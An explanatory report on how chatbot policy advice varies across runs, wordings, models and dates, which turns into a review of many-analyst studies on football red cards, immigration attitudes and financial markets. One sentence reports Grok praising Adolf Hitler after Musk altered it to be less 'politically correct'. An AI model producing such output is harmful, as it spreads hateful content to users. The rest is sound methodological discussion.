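# How much AI policy advice varies across samples, prompts and models

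## Where variation in AI advice comes from and when it matters

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text piece by piece. People in government now ask these chatbots policy questions. An official who asks the same question again, rephrases it or switches to another company's model may get a different recommendation. Researchers have begun to measure this variation, borrowing much of their method from many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

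### Officials who ask chatbots for advice

The fullest public record is from the UK. In March 2025, after a freedom of information request from *New Scientist*, the government released the prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT in that role, and the replies. Most of the prompts in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) are requests for definitions or for podcasts to appear on, but one is a policy question about why small and medium-sized British businesses are slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and then five possible measures, including government grants, training programmes and awareness campaigns, although Kyle had not asked for remedies. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison defended Kyle's experimenting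 but pointed out that the logs do not show how much he relied on the answers. The department later said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

As Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used AI "for a second opinion", as Danh (2025) reported in *AI in government?*. He asked, for example, what other countries or people had done, and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". Two answers to questions this open can differ a lot. His spokesperson said that he did not put sensitive information into the tools, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

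The American case has higher stakes and weaker documentation. An official who was present told *TIME* that Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025 (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). Trump reportedly also asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome it. US forces seized Maduro weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (AFP, in The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. In a letter of 28 October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that the White House keep every prompt and output. Those records would show what Grok answered, but not whether it would have given the same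 answer to a second request five minutes later.

The evidence on civil servants is more general. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that they increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents, but gives no figure for how many do. Rules differ between countries. Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments let staff use certain AI tools but forbid using them to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the press. Singapore's government gives its officials its own chat tools, which the Institute for Government, a British think tank, has described as a precedent for the UK.

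### How a language model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token that could come next, based on the question and what it has already written. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A page of advice takes several hundred draws, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer make thousands.

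Temperature enters at the step from scores to probabilities. If token i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose a model has written "The government should" and only three continuations are in play: "raise" with a score of 2, "keep" with 1.5 and "cut" with 0. (The numbers are invented.)

| Temperature | "raise" | "keep" | "cut" |
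|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The formula is undefined at temperature zero, so by convention the software picks the token with the highest score. At any higher temperature it can also pick less probable tokens, and at temperature 1 this model would begin with something other than "raise" in more than four runs out of ten.

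The draws come from a random number generator, a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software draws the same tokens and the answer repeats exactly. A chatbot normally uses a new seed for each request, so its answer can change at the first draw where two tokens both have a reasonable chance.

Officials mostly cannot change these settings. When the Cambridge researchers Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed United Nations documents with a customised ChatGPT, the chat interface gave them no control over the settings, as Leam reports. Programmers with direct access to a model have more control, but some models still restrict it. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tried to run six models at four temperatures and found that GPT-5-mini accepted only its default of 1, while GPT-5.2 accepted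 a temperature only with its built-in reasoning switched off. One of Singapore's tools does let officials adjust how "creative" its answers are, according to the Institute for Government, and that control may well be temperature.

### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

AI answers can vary even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Cui and Alexander repeated each combination of model, prompt and temperature ten times on one data-analysis task, and some of the results at temperature zero pointed to different conclusions. This variation comes from how computers add numbers.

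1. A computer stores each number with a limited count of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100; adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the effect is the same in kind.

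2. Each token score is the end product of very many long sums. To save time, the chip splits a sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and then combines the partial results. How it splits the sum fixes the order of addition, and so the rounding.

3. A company that serves millions of users processes many requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are asking something at that moment, and the software often splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The scores for one official's question can therefore shift in their last digits because of strangers' traffic.

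4. Nearly always this changes nothing, because the leading token is well ahead. But where two tokens are almost tied, say "raise" at 2.0001 and "keep" at 2.0000, a change in the last digits can reverse their order, and the software then takes the other word.

5. Every later token depends on the text so far. An answer that has begun "The government should keep" goes on to defend keeping. A rounding difference has become a different recommendation.

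Fixing the seed does not help here, because at temperature zero there is no random draw for it to control. An office that runs an open model on its own machines can remove the effect by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this makes it somewhat slower. Users of commercial chatbots cannot do this. Temperature zero therefore reduces run-to-run variation but does not eliminate it. It also does not improve the advice, because choosing the most likely next word at each step is not the same as choosing the soundest advice.

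### The sources of variation

Runs with the same prompt, model and date differ because of chance in the sampling and rounding. Four other things can also change.

Wording is the source of variation that officials control most directly, usually without noticing. Kyle's log contains a possible small example. He asked ChatGPT "What does digital inclusion mean?" and then "What's the definition of digital inclusion?" The first answer lists five elements, including accessible design for people with disabilities. The second covers much the same ground in a single paragraph but omits accessible design, so a department that based a programme on it could leave that out. It is unclear from the log whether the answers differ because of the wording, ordinary variation between runs, or the first exchange still being in ChatGPT's context when it produced the second answer. Adding material to a prompt can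 matter as much as rephrasing it. The ODI, a British institute for data research, tested models on questions about UK government services and found that their replies became shorter and less accurate when the prompt included example answers to follow.

A persona is an instruction that gives the model a role or a prior opinion, such as "you are an economist who distrusts subsidies". It is part of the prompt's wording, but it should be considered separately from rewordings meant to ask the same question, because a persona asks for advice from a particular standpoint and the user may want the answer to change. This becomes a problem when the reader doesn't know that the prompt included a persona.

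Models differ because their developers train them on different text and reward different behaviour. The set-up around a model also affects its output. Leam describes how Turobov and Coyle put the same 63 United Nations documents through two workflows that both used OpenAI's GPT models. The customised chat version produced 713 labels for passages, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes. A script that sent in each document separately produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine. Both workflows found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, so they differed more in how they divided the material than in what they found in it.

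The last source of variation is the date of the question, because it can affect which version of the model answers. A model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff. Willison assumed that Kyle's question about small businesses had gone to GPT-4o, whose cutoff was September 2023, and expected the answer to be roughly an average of what people had published on the subject by then. Companies also replace or adjust models without changing the product name, sometimes with drastic results. House Judiciary Committee Democrats recall that in July 2025, after Musk had changed Grok to make it less "politically correct", the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler.

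*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines smaller changes from one day to the next. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 of them, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across different phrasings. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and there were clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. This is somewhat reassuring, but most policy advice is less a matter of fact than the simpler questions in the study. A change between Sunday and Monday could also come from a new version of the model, a new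 page found in a web search, or simply another run, and separating these causes would require several runs on each day.

The same caution applies to every source of variation in the list. If one answer from Claude differs from one answer from ChatGPT, the two models may disagree, or the difference may only reflect how much each model's answers vary from run to run. Measuring how much of the total spread is due to each source (its variance component) requires repeated runs of every combination.

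### Spread, error and bias

Spread is how far apart the answers to one question are. Error is how far a single answer is from the right one, and bias is the average signed error over many runs. Repeating a question measures spread directly, but not error or bias.

Suppose the right answer to some question is 20. One model answers 26 in ten runs out of ten. Another answers 17 five times and 23 five times. The first has no spread and a bias of 6. The second has a visible spread and no bias, and each of its answers is off by 3. Statisticians combine the two quantities in the formula

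mean squared error = bias² + variance

which gives 36 for the first model and 9 for the second. An official who chose the model that never wavered would have chosen the worse one.

Full Fact found consistent errors. On questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented the rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An official who checked one of those models against another could have found that both gave the same wrong answer.

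Variation in answers means different things for different kinds of question. The ODI reported "extremely high variance" in all the models it tested, and gave "What is Capital Gains Tax" as a question that leaves no room for inaccuracy. If two answers to it conflict, at least one is false. But informed people disagree about whether to require voter ID because they weigh fraud, access and cost differently, and varied answers may reflect that disagreement accurately. Ten identical recommendations would be more misleading than varied ones if an official took them as proof that the question was settled. Error and bias may not have a definite meaning for such questions, because both are measured against a right answer.

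### When variation changes a decision

Variation in AI advice matters when it is large enough to change which option a decision-maker would choose. This decision-relevant variance depends as much on the options available as on the AI's answers.

A legislator might ask a chatbot three times what rate a new tax should have and get 18, 20 and 22 per cent, a spread of four percentage points. If the vote is on whether the rate should be above or below 10 per cent, the spread is harmless because all three answers lead to the same vote. The same spread matters if the threshold is 20 per cent, since 18 and 22 lead to opposite votes and 20 gives no guidance.

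The flip rate is the share of repeated or reworded questions on which the recommended option changes. If the legislator repeats the question 20 times and 5 of the new answers favour the opposite side from the first answer, the flip rate is 25 per cent. The rate depends on which answers are compared, so two studies can report different rates for the same behaviour. If a share p of all runs favours one of two options, the chance that two runs picked at random disagree is 2p(1 − p). When 90 per cent of runs favour one option, 18 per cent of pairs therefore disagree, although only 10 per cent of answers differ from the majority.

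A flip rate also doesn't measure the size of a change. In the second vote, a move from 19.9 to 20.1 per cent counts as a flip, while a move from 21 to 60 per cent does not, even though the legislator would surely want to know about it.

When advice is written in prose, someone first has to decide what counts as an option. Kyle's answer on small businesses gave five measures without ranking them. If another run had dropped one of the ten reasons, it would hardly have mattered to a department that could fund only one scheme. A run that listed training first and grants last might have mattered, if a busy reader had assumed the list was in order of priority.

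## Twenty-nine research teams and one football dataset

The study that popularised the many-analyst approach asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same records and compared their answers.

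### The data and the procedure

A sports statistics company supplied records on all 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and gave the number of matches they had shared and the number of red cards the player had received from that referee. Most players' records went back to their first professional match. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the skin tone of the 1,586 players with photographs on a five-point scale from very light to very dark. The data listed each player's club and league when the company compiled the records, not when he received a card, and this weakness mattered later.

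The organisers recruited through Twitter, blogs and word of mouth. Of the 77 researchers who expressed interest, 61 stayed to the end, and 38 of those had a PhD. The project ran for 20 months.

1. Each team chose its own method and analysed the data without contact with the others.
2. The organisers circulated descriptions of the methods with the results removed. Each team received comments from about five others, who also rated their confidence in its approach from 1 to 7.
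3. The teams revised their analyses if they wished and submitted final reports.
4. Everyone saw all the results and debated them by email. One team leader noticed that some teams might have found no effect because they had adjusted for club and league. The organisers asked the ten teams that had done so to rerun their models without these variables, and let them choose which version to keep.
5. Analysts who knew a given technique checked the final analyses that used it for seven possible statistical flaws.

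One co-author, Molden, objected to letting teams keep club and league as variables. About 150 to 200 players per league moved each year, so Molden considered it a plain mistake to apply one year's club to a whole career. The organisers treated it as a defensible choice. Organisers of any many-analyst study have to make such rulings, which affect how much spread the study reports.

### What the teams found

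The organisers converted every result to an odds ratio. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio here is

odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin / odds for a player with very light skin

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If very light-skinned players are sent off in 40 of every 10,000 appearances, close to the overall rate in these data, an odds ratio of 1.31 means that very dark-skinned players are sent off in about 52.

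The median estimate was 1.31, and estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, or from about 36 to 116 sendings-off in the same example. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, meaning that a result this strong would be unlikely if skin tone and red cards were unrelated. Nine did not, and no team found a significant effect in the other direction. Two teams picked at random would therefore have disagreed about significance 44 per cent of the time.

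Six of the results show how loosely size and significance were connected:

| Statistical model | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| Multilevel and logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Logistic regression, clustered errors | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
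| Multilevel logistic regression (Bayesian) | 1.31 | 1.09 to 1.57 | Yes |
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

Two teams estimated 1.28, but only one of them found the result statistically significant. Another team's estimate was significant even though it was a negligible 1.03. The largest estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with a very wide range of effects.

The full range also overstates how much the teams disagreed. Only two teams reported anything above 1.71, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, an interquartile range of 0.18. Economists now call this kind of spread across analysts a nonstandard error. Most teams broadly agreed on the direction of the effect, but its estimated size and statistical significance depended a good deal on which team did the analysis.

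### The choices that differed

The teams differed most visibly in their covariates, the other variables they adjusted for. If defenders are sent off more often and dark-skinned players are more often defenders, part of the raw difference reflects position, and adjusting for position removes that part. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. All adjusted for the number of matches, but player position was the only other variable that more than half included. Three teams adjusted for nothing else, and one added seven variables.

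The teams also chose different families of statistical model. The median odds ratio was 1.34 for the 15 teams that used logistic models and 1.21 for the six that used linear models. The teams also differed in how they treated repeated appearances by the same people. A strict referee affects every row in which he appears, so the rows are not independent, and an analysis that ignores this will usually look more precise than it is. Five teams did not account for the repetition, and one of them reported an interval of 1.20 to 1.21.

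Silberzahn and colleagues then looked for characteristics of the teams that might explain the spread:

- **Expertise.** In the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials, 78 per cent found a significant effect, against 68 per cent of the rest. The estimates were equally dispersed in both groups.
- **Prior belief.** Team leaders' opinions before they saw the data had a correlation of only 0.14 with their final estimates. Opinions at the end had a correlation of about 0.4, which suggests that the analysts changed their minds in response to their results.
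- **Rated quality.** The median was 1.31 for the methods that other teams rated higher and 1.28 for the rest. The later check for specific flaws did not predict the estimates either.

With only 29 teams, these tests are weak. The interval around the correlation with prior belief runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior belief could have had a moderate influence. The finding on quality is also disputed. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reanalysis, *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023), found that results were more alike where peers had more confidence in the method.

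A single dataset cannot show how common such disagreement is. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts recheck one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original claim in only 34 of the 100 cases. Reanalyses supported claims from experiments more often than claims from observational data such as the football records, and self-rated expertise again made no visible difference. The analysts could read the original papers, which may have led them to choose methods closer to the published ones.

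### The design as a template

The football study has five features that other researchers can copy. Every analyst gets the same data, so differences in results cannot come from sampling different players. Every analyst also gets the same question. The analysts work independently, at least until they submit a first answer. They record their choices of method, so the organisers can link these to differences in results. The organisers report every result, including the odd ones, because leaving those out would understate the spread.

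The same design works for language models, with runs in place of teams and the prompt in place of the question. A thousand runs are also easier to arrange than a thousand research teams. Researchers have since given AI agents the same football data.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, sociologists at LMU Munich, objected in 2021 that the question was only superficially fixed. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean at least four things, and by their reading of the reports the teams had pursued all four:

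- Do dark-skinned players get more red cards on average? This needs no covariates at all.
- Do referees treat otherwise identical players differently because of skin tone? This requires adjusting for position and other legitimate reasons for a card.
- Which variables best predict red cards, and is skin tone among them?
- What turns up if one tries an unusual method? Some teams apparently saw this as their contribution to a crowd.

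Each reading has its own estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. Two teams with different estimands can both be right and report different numbers.

To test the objection, Auspurg and Brüderl chose the second reading, about discrimination, and ran every version of the analysis that they considered reasonable. They had three ways to handle each of age, height, weight, position, and club or country, and two ways to handle the share of matches won, which gave 486 models. The median odds ratio was 1.28, and every estimate was above 1. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the original teams.

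The objection accounts for a good part of the spread, but less than this comparison suggests. Without the two teams near 2.9, the original standard deviation falls from 0.45 to about 0.18, so two extreme results account for most of the gap. The 486 models also came from one pair of researchers who had already decided what was reasonable, and the models contain none of the coding errors or unusual data preparation that separate teams introduce. A fairer comparison uses the ten original teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were sure had studied discrimination. The standard deviation of their results was 0.10, a little over half the 0.18 for all the original teams except the two extreme ones.

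Fixing the estimand did not settle whether the effect was significant either. Of the 486 models, 68 per cent gave a significant result, almost exactly the share among the original teams. Club, the variable Molden had wanted to exclude, changed the estimate most.

More direct evidence comes from studies in which researchers tried to ask a clearer question from the start. Kowall and colleagues asked 16 groups of epidemiologists and statisticians whether marital status influences the incidence of cardiovascular disease, and told them to compare people who had never married with married people living with their partner. All the groups used the same European survey, but their estimates of relative risk ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, so never having married looked protective in some analyses and harmful in others.

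Most of this variation arose because some groups followed healthy people over time and counted new cases, as the organisers had intended, while others wholly or partly compared people at a single point in time. If never-married men more often die after a heart attack, a single-point comparison misses those who died and makes the unmarried look healthier than they are. With covariates and definitions held constant, the single-point comparison gave 0.76 and the follow-up analysis gave 1.10. When one team ran the follow-up analysis with every set of covariates the groups had chosen, the result ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16.

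This supports Auspurg and Brüderl but also shows how hard their advice is to follow. The organisers chose the words "influence" and "incidence" to signal a causal question about new cases, but several expert groups interpreted them differently. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) write in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* that "less ambiguous does not equal unambiguous". They suggest stating what would have happened to the same people under different circumstances, or describing the ideal experiment that the analysis imitates, but note that researchers rarely do either.

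Researchers may reach quite different answers even to a precise question. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Portner, Gallegos and colleagues had 146 teams estimate the effect of a policy three times. With few constraints, the interquartile range of the estimates was 3.1 percentage points. It rose to 4.0 when the organisers prescribed a research design, largely because teams did not follow the instructions properly. It fell to 2.4 only when the organisers also gave the teams pre-cleaned data.

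So a fixed estimand removes the part of the spread that comes from people answering different questions, and the rest can be read as disagreement about method. The remaining spread may still be large, and the answer may still be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unrecorded factor only modestly related to skin tone and red cards, such as minutes actually played, could make their own consistent result statistically insignificant.

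Measurements of how much policy advice varies should include the variation caused by vague questions. An official who asks a chatbot whether a subsidy "works" has specified much less than the football organisers did. If answers from different runs rest on different meanings of the word, that variation matters to the official, who sees only one of them. The remedy is to ask a more exact question, whereas disagreement about method calls for more analyses.

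### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Few projects can recruit 29 teams, so Silberzahn and colleagues advise a lone analyst to list every defensible version of the analysis, run them all and report all the results. This method, called multiverse analysis, produced the 486 football models. In a policy-relevant example that Kowall and colleagues mention, researchers published 66 estimates of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, one for each baseline period they might have used.

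The specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced, is a more structured version.

1. The analyst lists the specifications (complete sets of analytical choices) that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. A graph shows all the estimates, normally in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. If the low estimates all share one covariate, the reader can see it.
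3. A joint test asks how likely so many significant results would be if there were no effect at all. One way to find out is to shuffle the variable of interest at random, which destroys any real relationship, rerun every specification, and repeat this many times. The test is necessary because the specifications share the same data, so 300 significant results out of 486 are nothing like 300 independent confirmations.

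*Specification curve analysis* (2020), by the method's inventors, applies it to three published findings about discrimination against distinctively Black names and about hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

A multiverse analysis is systematic and takes little effort, but it contains only the options its designers thought of. It also gives every combination equal weight, including some that no specialist would choose. Independent analysts show which choices experts actually make, and have less reason to favour a publishable result. Researchers can combine the two approaches by splitting the teams' analyses into separate choices and recombining them, although some choices make sense only together.

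### The 2021 guidance

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) sets out ten practices recommended by a panel of 50 methodologists. Before recruiting, the lead team should set a minimum number of analysts and criteria for who may take part. It should fully describe the variables and state the question without revealing which methods it prefers or what it expects to find. The analysts should not discuss their work with each other until all have submitted their first reports. They should then hand over their results and code, and explain how they reached their conclusions. The lead team should publish every analysis that its analyst has not withdrawn, and report how many analyses were left out and why.

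The number of analysts a project needs depends on its purpose. One extra analyst may be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile. For example, two articles in the journal *Surgery* used the same database but reached opposite conclusions about whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after appendix removal. Estimating how much results vary takes many more analysts, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs more than a handful of respondents.

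All ten practices passed in the first round of voting, but the panel had already commented on the drafts and included organisers of earlier many-analyst studies, which made agreement more likely. None of the practices requires anyone to state an estimand, although the need to do so was the main lesson of the football dispute. Aczel and colleagues let the lead team decide how specific the question should be, because a loose question reveals how differently experts interpret it. The panel did not settle how to judge whether an individual analysis is valid, or how to measure the robustness of a conclusion.

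## Immigration and finance: how far apart research teams end up

Red cards are simply counted, which leaves analysts fairly little room to define the outcome, whereas policy questions usually involve looser concepts. With only 29 teams, the football study's organisers could also say little about why results differed. Two larger projects, on immigration and financial markets, gave harder questions to more analysts.

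### Seventy-three teams on immigration and the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams of social scientists test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. If the claim is right, a government that admits more immigrants may find it harder to keep voters' support for its welfare state.

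The teams used an international survey of 31 mostly rich countries, with up to five rounds between 1985 and 2016, that includes six questions about what governments should provide. The organisers added two measures of immigration: immigrants as a share of the population (the stock) and the net change in that stock (the flow). Each team first reproduced a well-known published analysis, then planned and ran its own, reported its estimates and chose one of three conclusions. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual incentive to look for a striking result.

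| Conclusion about the claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 54 | 61% |
| Supported | 23 | 26% |
| Not testable with these data | 12 | 13% |

There are 89 conclusions in total because 16 teams drew separate ones for immigrant stock and flow. (The article gives 28.5 per cent for "supported", but 23 of 89 is 25.8 per cent.) Two conclusions picked at random would differ 55 per cent of the time. "Rejected" is weaker than it sounds because it generally covered inconclusive results as well as evidence of no effect.

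Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates, and these differed in direction, which the football results had hardly done. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. A government that had commissioned one of these teams could have been told that immigration reduces support for social policy, that it increases support, or that the question could not be answered with the data.

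### How little the recorded choices explained

Breznau and colleagues expected to find what caused these differences. They checked every team's code and listed 166 features of the analyses and the analysts, from the choice of countries to the software. They kept the 107 features that at least three teams shared and used them to predict the results.

The research design explained 2.6 per cent of the total variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2 per cent, and 95.2 per cent remained unexplained. These factors explained somewhat more of the variance between teams, but still left 82 per cent of it unexplained, along with 80 per cent of the variance in the teams' conclusions. Even a team's own results only weakly predicted its conclusion, since the share of its tests that supported the conclusion accounted for only about a third of the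 variation in conclusions.

The unexplained 95 per cent must come almost entirely from the analysts' choices, because the same code run on the same data normally gives the same estimate. A statistical model of this kind mostly adds up the effects of separate choices, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination. For example, measuring immigration as a flow might lower the estimate only if the analyst also leaves out the 2016 survey, and a model that treats each choice separately would then show little effect from either. Breznau and colleagues searched for such combinations, but with 71 teams they could test only a few at a time. In a later simulation, combinations of choices explained much of the meaningful variation, although no single choice did. A reader of one report can therefore infer very little from the team's statistical method about how its answer compares with the others.

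The vagueness of the question is another possible explanation, as it was for the red cards. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), the sociologist Per Engzell objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. Attitudes to jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing need not all respond to immigration in the same way, and the stock and flow of immigrants are different measures. The objection is right about the design, but it probably doesn't account for most of the spread. The 107 features included both the survey question and the immigration measure, and the unexplained share was still 95 per cent. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke said they had meant to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

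### Whether the teams' politics shaped their estimates

Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The original study found no significant link between their answers and their results. Four years later, one of the organisers helped to overturn that finding, at least for a while.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) sorted the 71 teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 in between. Each estimate is the change in support for social policy, in standard deviations, when immigration rises by one standard deviation. The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, a gap of only 0.033. Adjusting for academic discipline, skills, experience and team size widened the gap to 0.085 (standard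 error 0.031). A gap of that size is about the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

The original analysis had adjusted for the teams' research designs when it looked for an effect of their opinions. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect, because opinions influence results through the choice of design. An analyst who hopes for a certain answer may stop searching once a reasonable-looking model produces it. They identified five choices whose combinations accounted for 68 per cent of the adjusted gap:

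- whether to merge the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to model countries and years as separate levels
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The 68 per cent is probably too high. The five choices gave 58 combinations, and Borjas and Breznau assigned each combination the average estimate of the models that used it. Where only one team used a combination, that average is the team's own result, so the combination "explains" it perfectly.

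Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who had earlier challenged the football study, reanalysed these data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). They reproduced the numbers but attributed the effect to three questionable modelling decisions. The most important was the adjustment for discipline. If a discipline category contains only one team, the adjustment absorbs that team's result completely, and the team no longer counts towards the estimated effect of opinion. This happened to four teams, whose 80 estimates on the whole contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

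In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that the charge of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. They had already acknowledged that the sample was small and the analysis exploratory.

Each side also ran a multiverse analysis. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and found an effect of ideology in 88 per cent of them, at a lenient threshold for significance. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary that quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's work, reports that they estimated 84 models and found an effect in only three models, all of which were the original preferred model or close variants of it. The two pairs used the same technique and the same data but reached opposite conclusions because each pair chose which models it considered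 reasonable.

This evidence does not prove an ideology effect. The raw gap is small and becomes large only after adjustment for discipline, and only nine teams opposed immigration. Testing for bias directly would require randomly assigning researchers' opinions about immigration, which an experimenter can do with AI agents but not with humans.

### 164 teams on one financial market

Menkveld's *Internet Appendix for "Non-Standard Errors"* documents the largest of these projects, in which 164 teams of finance researchers studied trading in EuroStoxx 50 futures. The value of these contracts follows an index of large euro-area companies. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. The teams tested six hypotheses, each that some feature of the market had not changed over time. For each hypothesis, every team had to choose a measure and report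 its average yearly change in per cent.

The project gave the nonstandard error its name. An ordinary standard error describes the uncertainty that comes from having one sample rather than another:

standard error = standard deviation of the estimate across samples, with the analysis held fixed

The nonstandard error describes the uncertainty that comes from having one analyst rather than another:

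nonstandard error = 75th percentile − 25th percentile of the estimates across teams, with the sample held fixed

Collecting more data does not necessarily reduce the nonstandard error, because it comes from researchers disagreeing about the best analysis. If they all agreed, it would be zero however small the sample was.

The organisers used the interquartile range because a few results were extreme. On the first hypothesis, about market efficiency, the median estimate was a decline of 1.1 per cent a year, but one team reported a rise of 74,491 per cent. That estimate pulled the mean up to 446 per cent and the standard deviation to more than 5,800. It had almost no effect on the interquartile range, which was 6.7 percentage points.

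Variation between teams and sampling error can be compared by expressing both as interquartile ranges. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is 1.35 times the standard deviation, so the median standard error for market efficiency, 2.5 points, corresponds to an interquartile range of about 3.4. The choice of team therefore added roughly twice as much uncertainty as sampling did. Across all six hypotheses, the two were broadly similar in size. Nearly all reports give only the standard error, which leaves out a source of uncertainty at least as large as the one they include.

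Unlike in the immigration study, much of the disagreement had an identifiable cause, which was that teams compared price changes over different intervals. A market is efficient in the relevant sense if its prices move like a random walk, so that past movements do not help to predict future ones. In a random walk, the variance of price changes grows in proportion to time, and many teams tested this by comparing variances over short and long intervals. When the organisers later asked the teams to match their work to a list of options, 127 chose comparisons within a day, such as one minute against five, and 37 chose days against weeks or months. The shorter comparisons tended to show falling efficiency, while some of the longer ones showed a rise.

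Results also depended on how teams calculated a trend. Suppose a measure falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. The relative changes are −50 per cent and +100 per cent, which average +25 per cent although nothing has changed overall. The logarithmic changes average zero. Teams that averaged daily relative changes and scaled them up to a year could get very large trends from ordinary noise.

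### How much peer feedback narrowed the results

After the first reports, 34 experienced researchers who had not taken part as analysts rated the papers and commented on them. The teams then revised their work over three further stages. By the end, the nonstandard error had fallen by 47 per cent across the six hypotheses, and the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles had fallen by 68 per cent. The reduction in the nonstandard error was significant over all the stages together, but not in any single stage.

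Menkveld gives the nonstandard errors for each later stage, in percentage points:

| Yearly change in | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Trading costs, all orders | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
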